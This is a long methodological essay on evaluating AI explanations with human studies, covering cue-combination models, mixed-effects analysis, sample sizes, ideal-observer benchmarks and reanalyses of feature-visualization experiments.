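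Other evaluators may use both their own knowledge and the tool's explanations but trust the weaker source too much. Suppose experts who score 90% on their own give equal weight to explanations that would yield only 60% alone. Their score would drop to 86%. Evaluators who start at 70% would instead improve by about a point, so the same weighting can make a tool appear to hurt experts but not novices.

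A tool can also help on most cases and mislead people on the others. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 85% on four-fifths of the items and lower it from 70% to 50% on the rest. The average is 78%, the same as before, so the cue model again gives 71% for the explanations alone, which fits neither kind of item. Where the explanations help, the model would give 81%, and on the other items they cancel out what evaluators already knew. In Mayne and colleagues' study, between roughly 6% and 15% of the explanations led every evaluator to the wrong prediction.

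The researcher can check the cue model by testing a third group that sees the explanations without the applications. A score of 71% would support the model's estimate. A score of 78% would suggest that the evaluators who saw both were only following the explanations, or that their own knowledge added nothing further. The check is imperfect because the third group still needs common sense to interpret an explanation such as "rejected because of high debt".

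The group with both sources can do better than either of the others even if nobody combines the two. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* (Scheller and Nardini, 2023) argues that the choice of comparison matters in such cases. Suppose half the evaluators would score 80% from knowledge and 60% from explanations, and the other half the reverse. Each single-source group would average 70%, but the group with both would average 80% if everyone relied on whichever source suited them better. To rule this out, the researcher has to test the same people in all three conditions and compare each person's combined score with their own best single score.

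### The main result

The plain difference should be the main result. If the researcher assigned people to the groups at random, it estimates the effect of giving people the tool, including the effect of any misuse, and it remains valid whichever row of the table is true. Guo and colleagues likewise define the "behavioral value" of an explanation as the causal effect of giving it to decision-makers. The bank also wants to know this effect, because its staff will not use the explanations as an ideal evaluator would.

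The cue model belongs in the interpretation of results. It helps explain why a tool that added eight points in one study added only two in another, and it can suggest that explanations contain more information than evaluators got from them. But its estimates are easy to misread when the gain is small. A rise from 70% to 72% could easily be luck, yet under the model it implies a tool that would score 60% alone. A useless tool will appear to have some strength in about half of experiments, because chance raises scores about as often as it lowers them, and the model produces no estimate when scores fall, so nothing offsets the rises. With 470 independent answers per group, the 95% interval for the first bank's tool alone runs from about 62% to 77%.

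The plain difference depends on the no-tool score, so it isn't a fair way to compare tools from different studies. The best remedy is to test the tools on the same items with comparable people. Where that's impossible, publishing both scores lets readers calculate any of the indices.

Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between group averages by the spread of individual scores, is larger in longer tests because they average out more of the noise in each person's score. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, reanalysed a reading experiment in which certain cues made people recognise words about 16 milliseconds faster. Cohen's *d* was 0.19 when they averaged each person's times over 20 words and 0.87 when they used all 420, although the effect was the same. A tool would likewise seem more effective in a longer test.

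### A model with people and items

The margin of error around the eight points depends on more than the number of answers. Some evaluators are better than others, and some pairs of applications are easier, so answers from the same person or to the same item tend to be alike. A mixed model allows for both. For a forced-choice test, it gives the probability of a right answer as

Φ(β₀ + β₁ × *tool* + *person* + *item* + *item effect* × *tool*),

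where *tool* is 1 for answers with the tool and 0 for answers without it. The *person* term is how much better or worse than average someone is, and the *item* term is how easy the question is. The *item effect* is how much more or less the tool helps on that item than on average. The model treats these three terms as random draws from bell curves and estimates how wide each curve is.

If all people and items were alike, β₀ would be *z*(0.70) = 0.52 and β₁ would be 0.25. Multiplying β₁ by √2 gives the 0.35 difference in *d'*. When people and items vary, β₁ describes a typical person on a typical item and is larger. For example, if the variances of the *person* and *item* terms add up to 0.5, the same two scores give a β₁ of 0.30. The researcher should therefore use the fitted model to calculate average scores with and without the tool, and report the difference in points with its confidence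 interval.

In the statistics language R, with the lme4 package, the model takes one line:

`glmer(correct ~ tool + (1 | person) + (tool | item), family = binomial("probit"))`

If each person answers questions both with and without the tool, `(tool | person)` replaces `(1 | person)`, because the tool may help some people more than others. *Bayesian Estimation of Signal Detection Models* (2017) shows how to fit related models for yes-or-no tests, including models whose two bell curves differ in width.

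A simpler analysis would calculate one score per person and compare the averages. As *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* points out, this gives equal weight to people who answered many questions and people who answered few, and makes it hard to include variables that change from question to question, such as response time. It also does not account for differences among the questions.

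### Why items are a sample

The bank wants to know whether explanations will help with future loan applications, so the 20 old pairs of applications are a sample, just as the evaluators are. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) warn that ignoring this second source of sampling produces too many false positives, and they suspect that this mistake explains many failures to replicate psychological experiments.

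If both groups answer the same items, differences in item difficulty cancel out, but differences in how much the tool helps on each item do not. Suppose the explanations are useless on average, but by chance help on some items and confuse people on others, so that their effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 15 points. In a test with 20 items, the average effect will typically be off by 15/√20 = 3.4 points. With the equivalent of 470 independent answers per group, an analysis that ignores this variation gives a standard error of 2.9 points, while the true one is 4.4. About one study in five will then find a significant effect, instead of one in twenty.

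More evaluators would not help, because they would all answer the same 20 items. Even with a million evaluators, a real gain of eight points would reach significance only about two times in three. Judd and colleagues find the same kind of limit in general, and show that adding items often greatly raises the chance of detecting an effect.

This problem has affected published conclusions. The first study in *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars* supported its hypotheses when the researchers averaged over the items that people judged, but not when they used a mixed model. Mixed models did support the hypotheses in later studies with more powerful designs. The original analysis had therefore found effects in the right direction but overstated their certainty.

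Researchers who test explanations increasingly include terms for individual items in their statistical models. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,277 people made 14,789 judgements about whether a text was written by a person or an AI. The statistical model had terms for each person and each of the 678 texts. It also let the effect of explanations differ between human and AI texts, because some explanations in a pilot study seemed to favour the answer "human". It did not let the effect vary among texts of the same kind, which can make margins of error too narrow. The problem is probably slight with 678 texts, since a standard deviation of 15 points in the effect across texts would add an error of only 0.6 points. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) also accounts for some items being harder than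 others but, as described, not for the support helping more on some items.

How much results depend on the particular items varies between studies. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which tested explanations of medical images, a statistical model with terms for people and images fitted the data far better than one without them. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), where people classified news articles with an AI's help, the estimated variation between articles was zero. But that estimate came from a model of when people would change their decisions, fitted to only 372 decisions about 60 articles. With about six decisions per article, the study could easily have missed real differences between articles.

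### How many answers the test needs

By convention, a study should have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect it is looking for. For two groups with expected scores *p*₀ and *p*₁ and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers per group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

For scores of 70% and 78%, the required sample is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.17)/0.0064, or about 470 answers per group. A study with 100 answers per group would detect the gain about one time in four, and only when chance raised the measured gain to 12 points or more. Brysbaert and Stevens describe how small studies inflate published effects this way. The other indices would also be inflated. Measuring 82% instead of 78% raises the normalized gain from 0.27 to 0.40 and the tool's implied score from 71% to 77%.

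Collecting 470 independent answers would take 470 people answering one question each. If each person answers *m* questions and answers within a person correlate at *r*, the researcher needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many answers. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that people's true scores differ with a standard deviation of about ten points. With 20 questions each, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the researcher needs about 917 answers from 46 people per group.

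| Questions per person | People per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 470 |
| 10 | 69 | 690 |
| 20 | 46 | 920 |
| 40 | 35 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 28 | 2,800 |

Lengthening the test beyond about 20 questions saves few participants, and no test length would bring the number needed below 24 per group. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* also concludes that, in general, adding people increases power more than adding trials, although it finds conditions in which researchers can trade one for the other with little loss. Researchers usually have to guess the correlation before the study. If it turns out to be 0.10, the 20-question test needs 69 people per group, so it is worth running a pilot study to estimate the correlation first.

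These figures leave out the variation between items. If the tool's effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 15 points, 46 people answering the same 20 items would be too few, and adding more people would not fix this. Writing 80 items and giving each person a random 20 solves the problem without making the test longer. About 70 people per group would then be enough. With 200 items, about 53 would be enough.

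The no-tool score affects the number of answers needed even more. Detecting a rise from 90% to 92.7%, the same normalized gain as before, takes about 1,700 independent answers per group. For a tool with a *d'* of 0.80, the number is about 190 if evaluators would score 60% without it, and about 3,400 if they would score 90%. Replacing easy items with ones that common sense can't settle may therefore help more than recruiting ten times as many people.

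## Ideal-observer baselines

In the loan test, explanations raised scores from 70% to 78%. That result is modest if evaluators could have reached 100%, but excellent if nobody could have scored above 80%. To find the highest achievable score, a researcher can calculate the score of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of a stated set of information. Even an ideal observer makes mistakes when that information does not determine the answer.

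The researcher calculates the ideal observer's score twice, first with only the information that the no-tool group has and then with the tool's output added. Each score is the best that anyone could expect to achieve with that information.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to judge experiments with charts. In its example, a person decides each day whether to salt a car park. They lose 10 points if they salt and it doesn't freeze, and 100 if they don't salt and it does. It freezes on about 8% of days, so someone who ignores the forecast does best by never salting, and loses 7.96 points a day on average. An ideal reader of a chart that shows the forecast's uncertainty loses 5.69, so the chart is worth at most 2.27 points a day. If participants were paid a dollar per trial, minus a cent for each point lost, the ideal reader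 would earn 94.3 cents and someone who never looked at the chart 92.0 cents, so participants would have little reason to look.

Wu and colleagues compare people with an ideal observer who knows only how often it freezes, rather than with random guessing. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to salt would lose about 8.6 points a day, which is worse than never salting.

### From the prior to the benchmark

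Guo and colleagues extend the method to explanations. They describe a task by its states, actions, payoffs and signals. In a loan decision, the unknown state is whether the applicant will repay, and the actions are to lend or refuse. The payoff could be one point for each right decision. The signals are whatever the loan officer sees, such as the application, the model's prediction and an explanation.

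The ideal observer knows the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of signals and states occurs. It works out how likely each state is, given the signals, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Its average score with signals *V* is

*R*(*V*) = Σ *p*(*v*) × max Σ *p*(*s* | *v*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

The inner sum adds up the payoffs *u* of an action *a* over the states *s*, weighting each payoff by the probability of its state. The maximum picks the best action, and the outer sum averages over everything the observer might see.

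In the following invented example, four kinds of people apply for loans. The explanation highlights the part of the application that most influenced the model's output.

| Application | Repays | Defaults | Model | Explanation highlights | Officers without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 0.46 | 0.04 | Approve | Finances | Lend |
| Irregular income | 0.03 | 0.07 | Approve | Finances | Lend |
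| Several recent loans | 0.06 | 0.14 | Reject | Recent loans | Lend |
| High debt | 0.05 | 0.15 | Reject | Finances | Refuse |

The officers see the application and the model's prediction. They overrule the model when it rejects people with several recent loans, because they see no reason for the rejection.

An observer who knows only that 60% of applicants repay should lend to everyone, and is right 60% of the time. This is the prior-only baseline. An observer who reads the applications should lend only to people with no warning signs, and is right 0.46 + 0.07 + 0.14 + 0.15 = 82% of the time. This is the benchmark. Other sets of information give scores in between:

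| What the ideal observer knows about each case | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| The explanation | 68% |
| The officers' decision | 70% |
| The officers' decision and the explanation | 78% |
| The full application | 82% |

Guo and colleagues define three values from such scores. The theoretic value of explanation is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 22 points. It is the same for every explanation because it measures how much anyone could gain by using the application perfectly. The explanation alone provides 8 of these points, and the other 14 require information from the application.

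The human-complementary value is the part that the officers have not captured. To calculate it, the researcher gives the ideal observer the officers' decisions in place of the applications. The observer scores 70% with these decisions, which leaves 12 points to gain. The explanation adds 8 of them by identifying applicants with several recent loans. The remaining 4 come from applicants with irregular incomes, whom neither the officers nor the explanation identifies.

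The behavioral value is the effect of the explanation on the officers' own score, which only an experiment can measure. Suppose the officers with explanations refuse half of the applicants with several recent loans, which raises their score from 70% to 74%. The behavioral value is then 4 points. The officers would have scored 78% by always following the model.

All of these values depend on the payoffs. Suppose a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. An observer with no signals then refuses everyone, at a cost of 60 units per 100 applications. Neither the explanation nor the officers' decisions reduce this cost alone. Together they reduce it to 55, because they identify a group of applicants just safe enough to lend to. So two signals can be useful together even if neither has any value alone. If the right payoffs are unclear, Guo and colleagues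 recommend repeating the calculation over a range of payoffs and reporting the lowest value.

### Why an ideal observer needs no explanation

An ideal observer who has read the application scores 82% with or without the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction never changes the score of an ideal observer who has both.

The explanation cannot raise the ideal observer's best score, because the observer could derive the explanation from the application. The observer can therefore follow any strategy that uses the explanation, such as "refuse if it highlights recent loans", without being shown it. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which says that processing a signal cannot make it more informative about the state. By the same argument, the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal observer who has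 the model's whole input.

Anyone who gives people explanations is assuming that those people don't use the input perfectly. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of people who could benefit. Some read the application imprecisely and can find an explanation easier to read. Others form the right beliefs but choose inconsistently, and an explanation can help them judge whether to trust the model's prediction.

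An explanation can also be useful because its reader has limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. In principle the messages contain the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Decoding creates information this person can use, although it adds nothing for an observer with unlimited computing power.

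### When the observer does not know the model

The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the joint distribution. In a test of simulatability, the state is the model's output. If the model is deterministic, an observer who knew the joint distribution of inputs and outputs would already know every answer, whereas real evaluators take such tests because they don't know the model.

Suppose a bank uses one of two models, each equally likely. One rejects everyone with high debt, and the other rejects everyone with an irregular income. An evaluator learns that the model has rejected somebody with both problems, and must predict its decision on somebody with high debt and a steady income. Both models would have rejected the first person, so without an explanation even an ideal observer is right only half the time. With the explanation "rejected because of high debt", the observer can tell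 which model the bank uses and always predicts correctly.

The theorem does not apply here because the explanation depends on the model's internals as well as its input and output. It also does not apply to Guo and colleagues' own auditing example, where the question is which of two models is running. It does apply to Li and colleagues' questions about currencies, which a language model could answer equally well from the text alone.

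Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, calculate a limit on how much a tool can add in such cases. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's answer, beyond what the observer can learn from the new input, the examples seen so far and anything the model says about itself. The tool can raise the ideal observer's accuracy by at most

√(*I*/2),

with *I* measured in natural units (nats). In the example of the two models, the explanation settles an even choice, so *I* = ln 2 = 0.69. The limit is 59 points and the actual gain is 50. If *I* is zero, the tool adds nothing.

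Zhong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the evaluators didn't know the model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten fields. The evaluator, a pair of larger language models, saw ten decisions, inferred a rule and applied it to the other cases. In some conditions it also saw the output of an interpretability tool. The most helpful tool was RelP, which estimates how much each field contributed to a decision.

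The experiment included a program that sampled decision rules consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote among them, which approximates an ideal observer without a tool.

| Evaluator | Models trained to give no explanations | Models trained to give misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, no tool | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Language models with RelP | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Voting program, no tool | 77.1% | 78.5% |

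With the first group of models, RelP added 4.7 points, but the program scored 2.1 points higher than the language models just by making better use of the same ten examples. With the second group, the program did almost as well as the language models with RelP. The program had an advantage because it knew what form the rules took. The margins of error are about plus or minus two points.

The voting program didn't have RelP's output, so these results don't show that RelP would be useless to an ideal observer. A coding agent's automated search later produced an evaluator that combined RelP with rules suggested by a program. It averaged about 81% on the first group and 79.5% on the second, roughly four points and one point above the voting program. This suggests that RelP adds something even when the examples are used well, at least for the first group.

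RelP helped most when examples were scarce, perhaps because the tool partly replaces what evaluators would otherwise learn about the model from examples. With three examples instead of ten, its advantage over the language models without a tool was about ten points. Researchers who give evaluators very few examples will therefore measure a larger contribution from the tool than those who give them many.

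### Efficiency

Perception researchers compare people with an ideal observer by calculating their efficiency:

efficiency = (human *d'* / ideal *d'*)².

*Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* describes efficiency as the fraction of the relevant information that a person uses. The ratio of *d'* values is squared because the squared *d'* values of independent pieces of evidence add up. If the pieces are equally informative, an ideal observer given only a quarter of them has half the *d'*, so its efficiency is 25%.

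In the forced-choice loan test, evaluators had a *d'* of 0.74 without explanations and 1.09 with them. If an ideal observer had a *d'* of 2, it would score 92%, and the evaluators' efficiency would be 14% without explanations and 30% with them. Their 78% accuracy with explanations is 85% of the ideal observer's, which makes them look much closer to ideal than they are, partly because guessing alone would score 50%.

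An efficiency of 30% would not be unusually low. *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* cites research in which people made perceptual decisions with efficiencies of up to about 50%. Judging loans is a different kind of task, but people who fall well short of an ideal observer may still be performing as well as can be expected.

People can have low efficiency even when they haven't missed any information. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* considers observers who choose each answer with the probability they assign to it, instead of always choosing the likelier one. If one answer is 70% likely in every case, such an observer is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, despite knowing everything an ideal observer knows. Advice to always pick the likelier answer would help this observer more than better explanations would.

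Two technical problems can distort efficiency. Some perception papers calculate *d'* from a forced-choice score as 2 × *z*(score) instead of √2 × *z*(score). Using one formula for the human and the other for the ideal observer doubles or halves the efficiency, though using either formula for both leaves it unchanged. Efficiency is meaningless when the ideal observer makes no errors, because its *d'* is then infinite and everyone else's efficiency is zero.

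### Simulated users and simple rules

When nobody can write down the joint distribution, a researcher can train a machine-learning model to answer the test questions. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, record what a participant would see in each question, such as a person's details and an explanation, along with the right answer. They train a model to predict the answer from what the participant would see, then test it on new questions. Researchers can repeat this for each kind of explanation and discard unpromising ones before paying any participants.

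Chen and colleagues compared such programs with people on several tasks, including predicting a model's output and saying whether the output would rise if one feature of the input increased. The program's scores below are after 1,000 training examples.

| Task | Explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Predict the effect of a change | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
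| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |

On both tasks, LIME was the most helpful explanation for people as well as for the program. But people scored far lower than the program, and Chen and colleagues warn against using the program's accuracy to predict human performance. On the second task, only some of the 20 crowd workers learned to use the LIME explanations well.

The two columns for the first task are not fully comparable. The human scores come from Hase and Bansal's students, who saw explanations only for practice examples, while the program saw an explanation of each case it had to predict. LIME's weights add up to an approximation of the model's output, so the program could probably read the answer from them. That would be label leakage, and a score of 100% would then be little evidence that LIME teaches anyone how the model works.

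The program's score without explanations also rose with practice, from 82.3% after 16 examples to 88.7% after 1,000. With enough examples and a suitable design, the program could in principle learn the model completely and would no longer need explanations. The second task avoids this problem because each question could involve a different model, and the program couldn't memorise them all. LIME's large advantage there therefore came from the information it gave about models the program didn't know.

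A trained program only approximates an ideal observer, since a better design or more data might raise its score. Guo and colleagues add that an explanation can be more useful than its value on its own suggests. For example, a note that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants does little to predict whether any of them will repay, but it could prompt a loan officer to rely on other knowledge.

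Simple rules are the easiest prior-only observers to build. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, one such rule is to repeat the model's most common answer to each question. For Zimmermann and colleagues' partly covered photographs, a rule might choose the copy in which the main object is easier to see. The ideal observer without the tool must do at least as well as the best such rule, so if a rule performs well, the task requires little information from the tool.

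If people with the tool score no better than a rule that ignores it, their accuracy alone is no evidence that they learned anything from the tool, though they may still have used some information. The loan officers who checked the model's decisions scored 78% with explanations, less than the 80% they would have scored by approving everything, but their *d'* was 1.04.

Wu and colleagues split this kind of shortfall into belief loss and optimization loss. Belief loss comes from failing to tell different cases apart, and optimization loss comes from choosing badly given what one knows. To separate the two, the researcher gives people's answers to an ideal observer and sees how well it does with them. But yes-or-no answers are too coarse for this. When the officers answer no, the decision is still slightly more likely to be sound than unsound, so the ideal observer would approve it anyway and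 score 80%, as if the officers had no information. Asking the officers how likely each decision is to be sound would show what they know.

### Estimating the scores from real data

A researcher can fill in a table with four kinds of application by counting cases. But every X-ray image is different, and so is almost every text. If the researcher treats each one as a separate kind of case, the ideal observer has seen each kind once, with its outcome, and gets a perfect score on the same data by memorising the outcomes. This overfitting makes the benchmark far too high.

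Guo and colleagues avoid it by coarsening the data, grouping similar cases and treating each group as one signal. They learn how often each state occurs in each group from one half of the data, then check the resulting decisions on the other half. With many small groups, the observer does much better on the first half than on the second. They therefore choose the grouping with the highest overall score among those whose scores on the two halves differ by less than a small tolerance, such as 0.01. The overall score includes the cases used for learning, so a third, untouched dataset would give a cleaner estimate.

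Coarsening discards information, so the estimated benchmark can be lower than what people could achieve with the original images. Guo and colleagues therefore say that participants in a matching experiment should see the same coarsened signals. That keeps the comparison valid but makes the task less realistic, since a doctor examines one patient's X-ray, not a composite of similar ones. If participants see the originals, the benchmark is no longer an upper limit, and scoring just below it does not prove that there was little left to gain.

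*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses trained predictors instead of groups. One predicts the state from people's decisions alone, and the other from their decisions and a new signal, such as an AI's prediction. An ideal observer acts on each predictor, and the difference in average payoff estimates what the signal could add. The researcher has to test the predictors on held-out data and check that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

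People may also know things that the model's input leaves out, such as a doctor who can see that a patient looks unwell. The ideal observer's score from the recorded data is then too low a benchmark. Guo and colleagues check for such private knowledge by adding people's decisions to the data and seeing whether the ideal observer's score rises. If it does, the higher score is the better benchmark, although it still includes only the private knowledge that affected those decisions.

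*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a statistical test for the same question. The test checks whether experts' judgements still predict the outcome among cases with the same recorded features. One application compares a standard risk score with emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients to hospital. If the doctors' judgements add nothing beyond the recorded data, their departures from the score are noise.

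### The chest X-ray example

Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with a medical decision. The state is whether a patient has cardiac dysfunction, which the researchers infer from blood tests, and the action is whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while no biopsy always scores 0.5. The signals include chest X-rays, a model's prediction and one of four kinds of explanation.

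The theoretic value of explanation was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, so the baseline must be about 0.5, the payoff for never performing a biopsy. With these payoffs, each correct biopsy gains 0.5 and each needless one loses 0.5. A value of 0.12 therefore means that, per 100 patients, the ideal observer would perform 24 more correct biopsies than needless ones, for instance 30 correct and 6 needless.

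Explanations therefore had room to help, but all four were worth much less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the missing information from the X-ray. The two that showed similar patients, one with the same prediction and one with a different prediction, were more informative by themselves than LIME and SHAP.

The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the human decisions captured almost none of the available value. But Guo and colleagues inferred these decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports, rather than using real decisions about biopsies, and they chose the 0.5 payoff for demonstration. The example illustrates the calculation but provides little evidence about how much doctors could gain from explanations.

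### Reading the gaps

Together, the scores can help explain why a tool did or didn't raise performance:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The full input hardly improves on the prior-only baseline | The task leaves no room for any explanation to help |
| The full input is valuable, but people's decisions already capture most of that value | These people have little left to gain |
| People have much to gain, but the explanation adds little to their decisions even for an ideal observer | The explanation lacks the missing information |
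| The explanation adds a lot for an ideal observer but little for people | The tool is informative, and people use it badly |

The invented loan officers fit the last row. The explanation could have added 8 points to their decisions but added only 4, so the bank should try training them to use it before looking for another tool. In the third row, a different explanation is the better remedy, although an explanation with little information of its own could still help by directing people to the right part of the input. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed two studies of AI advice, they found substantial missing information in some explanations from one study and very little in most explanations from the other.

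Researchers can also design explanations to supply information that people's own decisions lack. Guo, Wu and colleagues developed a version of SHAP that highlights the features behind that information. In an experiment with crowd workers, those who saw both this version and ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than those who saw only ordinary SHAP.

The behavioral value can exceed the theoretic value when people without explanations do worse than the prior-only baseline. Part of their improvement with explanations then comes from catching up with an observer who knows nothing about the individual case. Guo and colleagues consider this a sign of poor task design, because telling participants how common each state is could have produced some of the same improvement.

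## Reanalysis of studies of visual explanations

Many of the best-known experiments on visual explanations used forced choice, so response bias hardly affects their scores. Their baselines are a harder problem, because some researchers compared their participants with people who saw no explanation, and others only with random guessing. The studies report percentages or log odds. Every d' below, and every estimate of how well people would do with a tool alone, was calculated from those figures.

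### Synthetic images and photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared feature visualizations with a simpler alternative, ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same unit. Participants saw two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's range of activation and one from the bottom, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly. Most trials also showed nine examples that activated the unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, either all feature visualizations or all photographs. The remaining trials had no examples.

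Borowski and colleagues report that ten people who knew this kind of network, tested on 45 units, were right 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no examples. Common sense helps little here, because someone who doesn't know what a unit responds to has no reason to prefer a picture of a dog to one of a bridge. Almost all of the 32 points above chance therefore came from the synthetic images. Even if "close to chance" meant 55%, the cue formula would still put accuracy from the synthetic images alone at 82%.

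The 82% figure is less certain. Borowski and colleagues ran a second experiment with 23 experts and laypeople, and Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the test online with 130 crowd workers for each kind of example.

| Participants | Photographs (reported) | Synthetic images (reported) | *d'*, photographs | *d'*, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 92% | 82% | 1.99 | 1.29 |
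| 23 experts and laypeople | 91% | 72% | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 260 crowd workers | 84% | 65% | 1.41 | 0.54 |

Photographs gave a higher d' than synthetic images in every experiment, by between 0.7 and 1.1. But the d' for synthetic images fell by more than half from the first row to the last. It's hard to say why, because the three experiments used different selections of units and the crowd workers answered far fewer questions each. Expertise is an unlikely reason, since experts and laypeople did about equally well in the second experiment.

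One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage as examples because the test items were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good answer for someone choosing between the two kinds of example, but it leaves open whether participants understood what the unit responds to or just matched pictures that looked alike.

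### Partly covered photographs

Matching similar pictures is less useful in the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, where both options are copies of one photograph with a different part covered. Photographs lost their advantage as examples in this test:

| Examples shown | Score (reported) | *d'* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.36 |
| Synthetic images | 67% | 0.62 |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside one important patch | 66–67% | 0.58–0.62 |

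(The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images.) Participants without examples had a d' of 0.36, so the cue formula gives a d' of 0.51 for the synthetic images alone. People who had only the information in these images would be right about 64% of the time.

The published error bars imply a margin of about 5 points around the 7-point gain, so the true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 12 points. If the no-example score stays at 60%, that range corresponds to 57% to 70% for the images alone.

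Even this margin is probably too narrow, because it leaves out the variation between the 18 units that everyone judged. If the gain had a standard deviation of 15 points across units, the margin would grow to about 8.5 points and the interval would include zero. The 15-point figure is an assumption, but scores did vary a lot between units. Most were near chance or a little above it, a few were high, and one was clearly below chance.

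This variation also affects the conversion to d'. Suppose the synthetic images raised accuracy from 60% to 91.5% on four of the 18 units and left it unchanged on the other 14. Average accuracy would still rise from 60% to 67%. But accuracy with the images alone would be 91% on the four units and 50% on the rest, for an average of 59% instead of 64%.

The groups were also not fully comparable. The researchers replaced people who saw examples but failed to get a practice block completely right within five attempts. They did not apply this rule to the group without examples, because the practice questions had no obvious answer without them. Some of the seven points may therefore come from removing people who found the task difficult.

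Seven points may still be a large part of what was achievable. The paper's two first authors took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. If 73% is about the best anyone can do with synthetic images, those images provided 7 of the 13 available points. Normalized gain, which assumes that 100% is possible, is only 0.18.

### Rules that need no examples

Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how well simple rules would do on the same photographs. One rule picks the copy in which the square hides less of the main object, and another picks the copy in which the square covers a plainer area, such as blue sky. Each rule was right about 63% of the time.

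These rules are prior-only observers, and they did slightly better than the people without examples. With 63% as the baseline, the gain from synthetic images shrinks from 7 points to 4, and an observer using only the images would score 61%. The participants' choices agreed most with a third rule, which picks the copy whose hidden part is less likely to attract attention. The participants probably relied on such cues even when they had examples.

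The 63% is the average of the scores of three of the researchers, who each judged by eye which square hid more of the main object. In the paper's appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues used the majority vote of the three instead, and the rule was right 70% of the time. No group of crowd workers reached an average of 70%, whatever examples they saw.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because voting cancels out individual mistakes, and three crowd workers with synthetic images might also do better by voting. Still, someone who is good at judging where the main object is could apparently reach 70% without learning anything about the unit.

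The recalculation supports Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic images offer no substantial advantage over simpler examples. The evidence that the images help at all in this task is weaker than the significant difference between 60% and 67% suggests.

### A newer kind of feature visualization

The synthetic images in both experiments came from a method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an alternative called MACO. It fixes the amounts of coarse and fine detail in an image at the average for natural photographs and adjusts only how that detail is arranged. The resulting images look more natural, especially for large networks.

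Fel and colleagues tested MACO with partly covered photographs. The units were the networks' outputs for particular classes, such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot. One group saw images from the 2017 method, two groups saw versions of MACO, and a control group saw no visualizations.

In a pilot with 42 people, the control group, which saw no visualizations, was right 83% of the time. The answer was often obvious because one of the two squares landed on the background. Because the control group revealed this problem before the main experiment, the researchers could move that square onto a different object or another part of the same object.

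Fel and colleagues analysed the results as log odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. Compared with the control group, the version of MACO that fades out the less important parts of the image raised the log odds by 0.69, and the version that shows the whole image raised them by 0.92, each with a standard error of 0.13. They found no significant difference between the 2017 method and the control group.

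The size of that difference follows from their other results. The first version of MACO was 0.69 above the control group and 0.43 above the 2017 method, which puts the 2017 method 0.26 above the control group. What these effects mean in percentage points depends on the control group's score:

| If the control group scored | 2017 method | MACO, partly faded | MACO, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 67% | 72% |
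| 60% | 66% | 75% | 79% |
| 70% | 75% | 82% | 85% |

The evidence that MACO helped is strong, since both effects are more than five times their standard errors. Fel and colleagues also write that the 2017 method does not help people understand deeper models, but this doesn't follow from their results. If the standard error for the 2017 method's effect was also about 0.13, the effect was twice its standard error and missed significance only after a correction for comparing every pair of groups.

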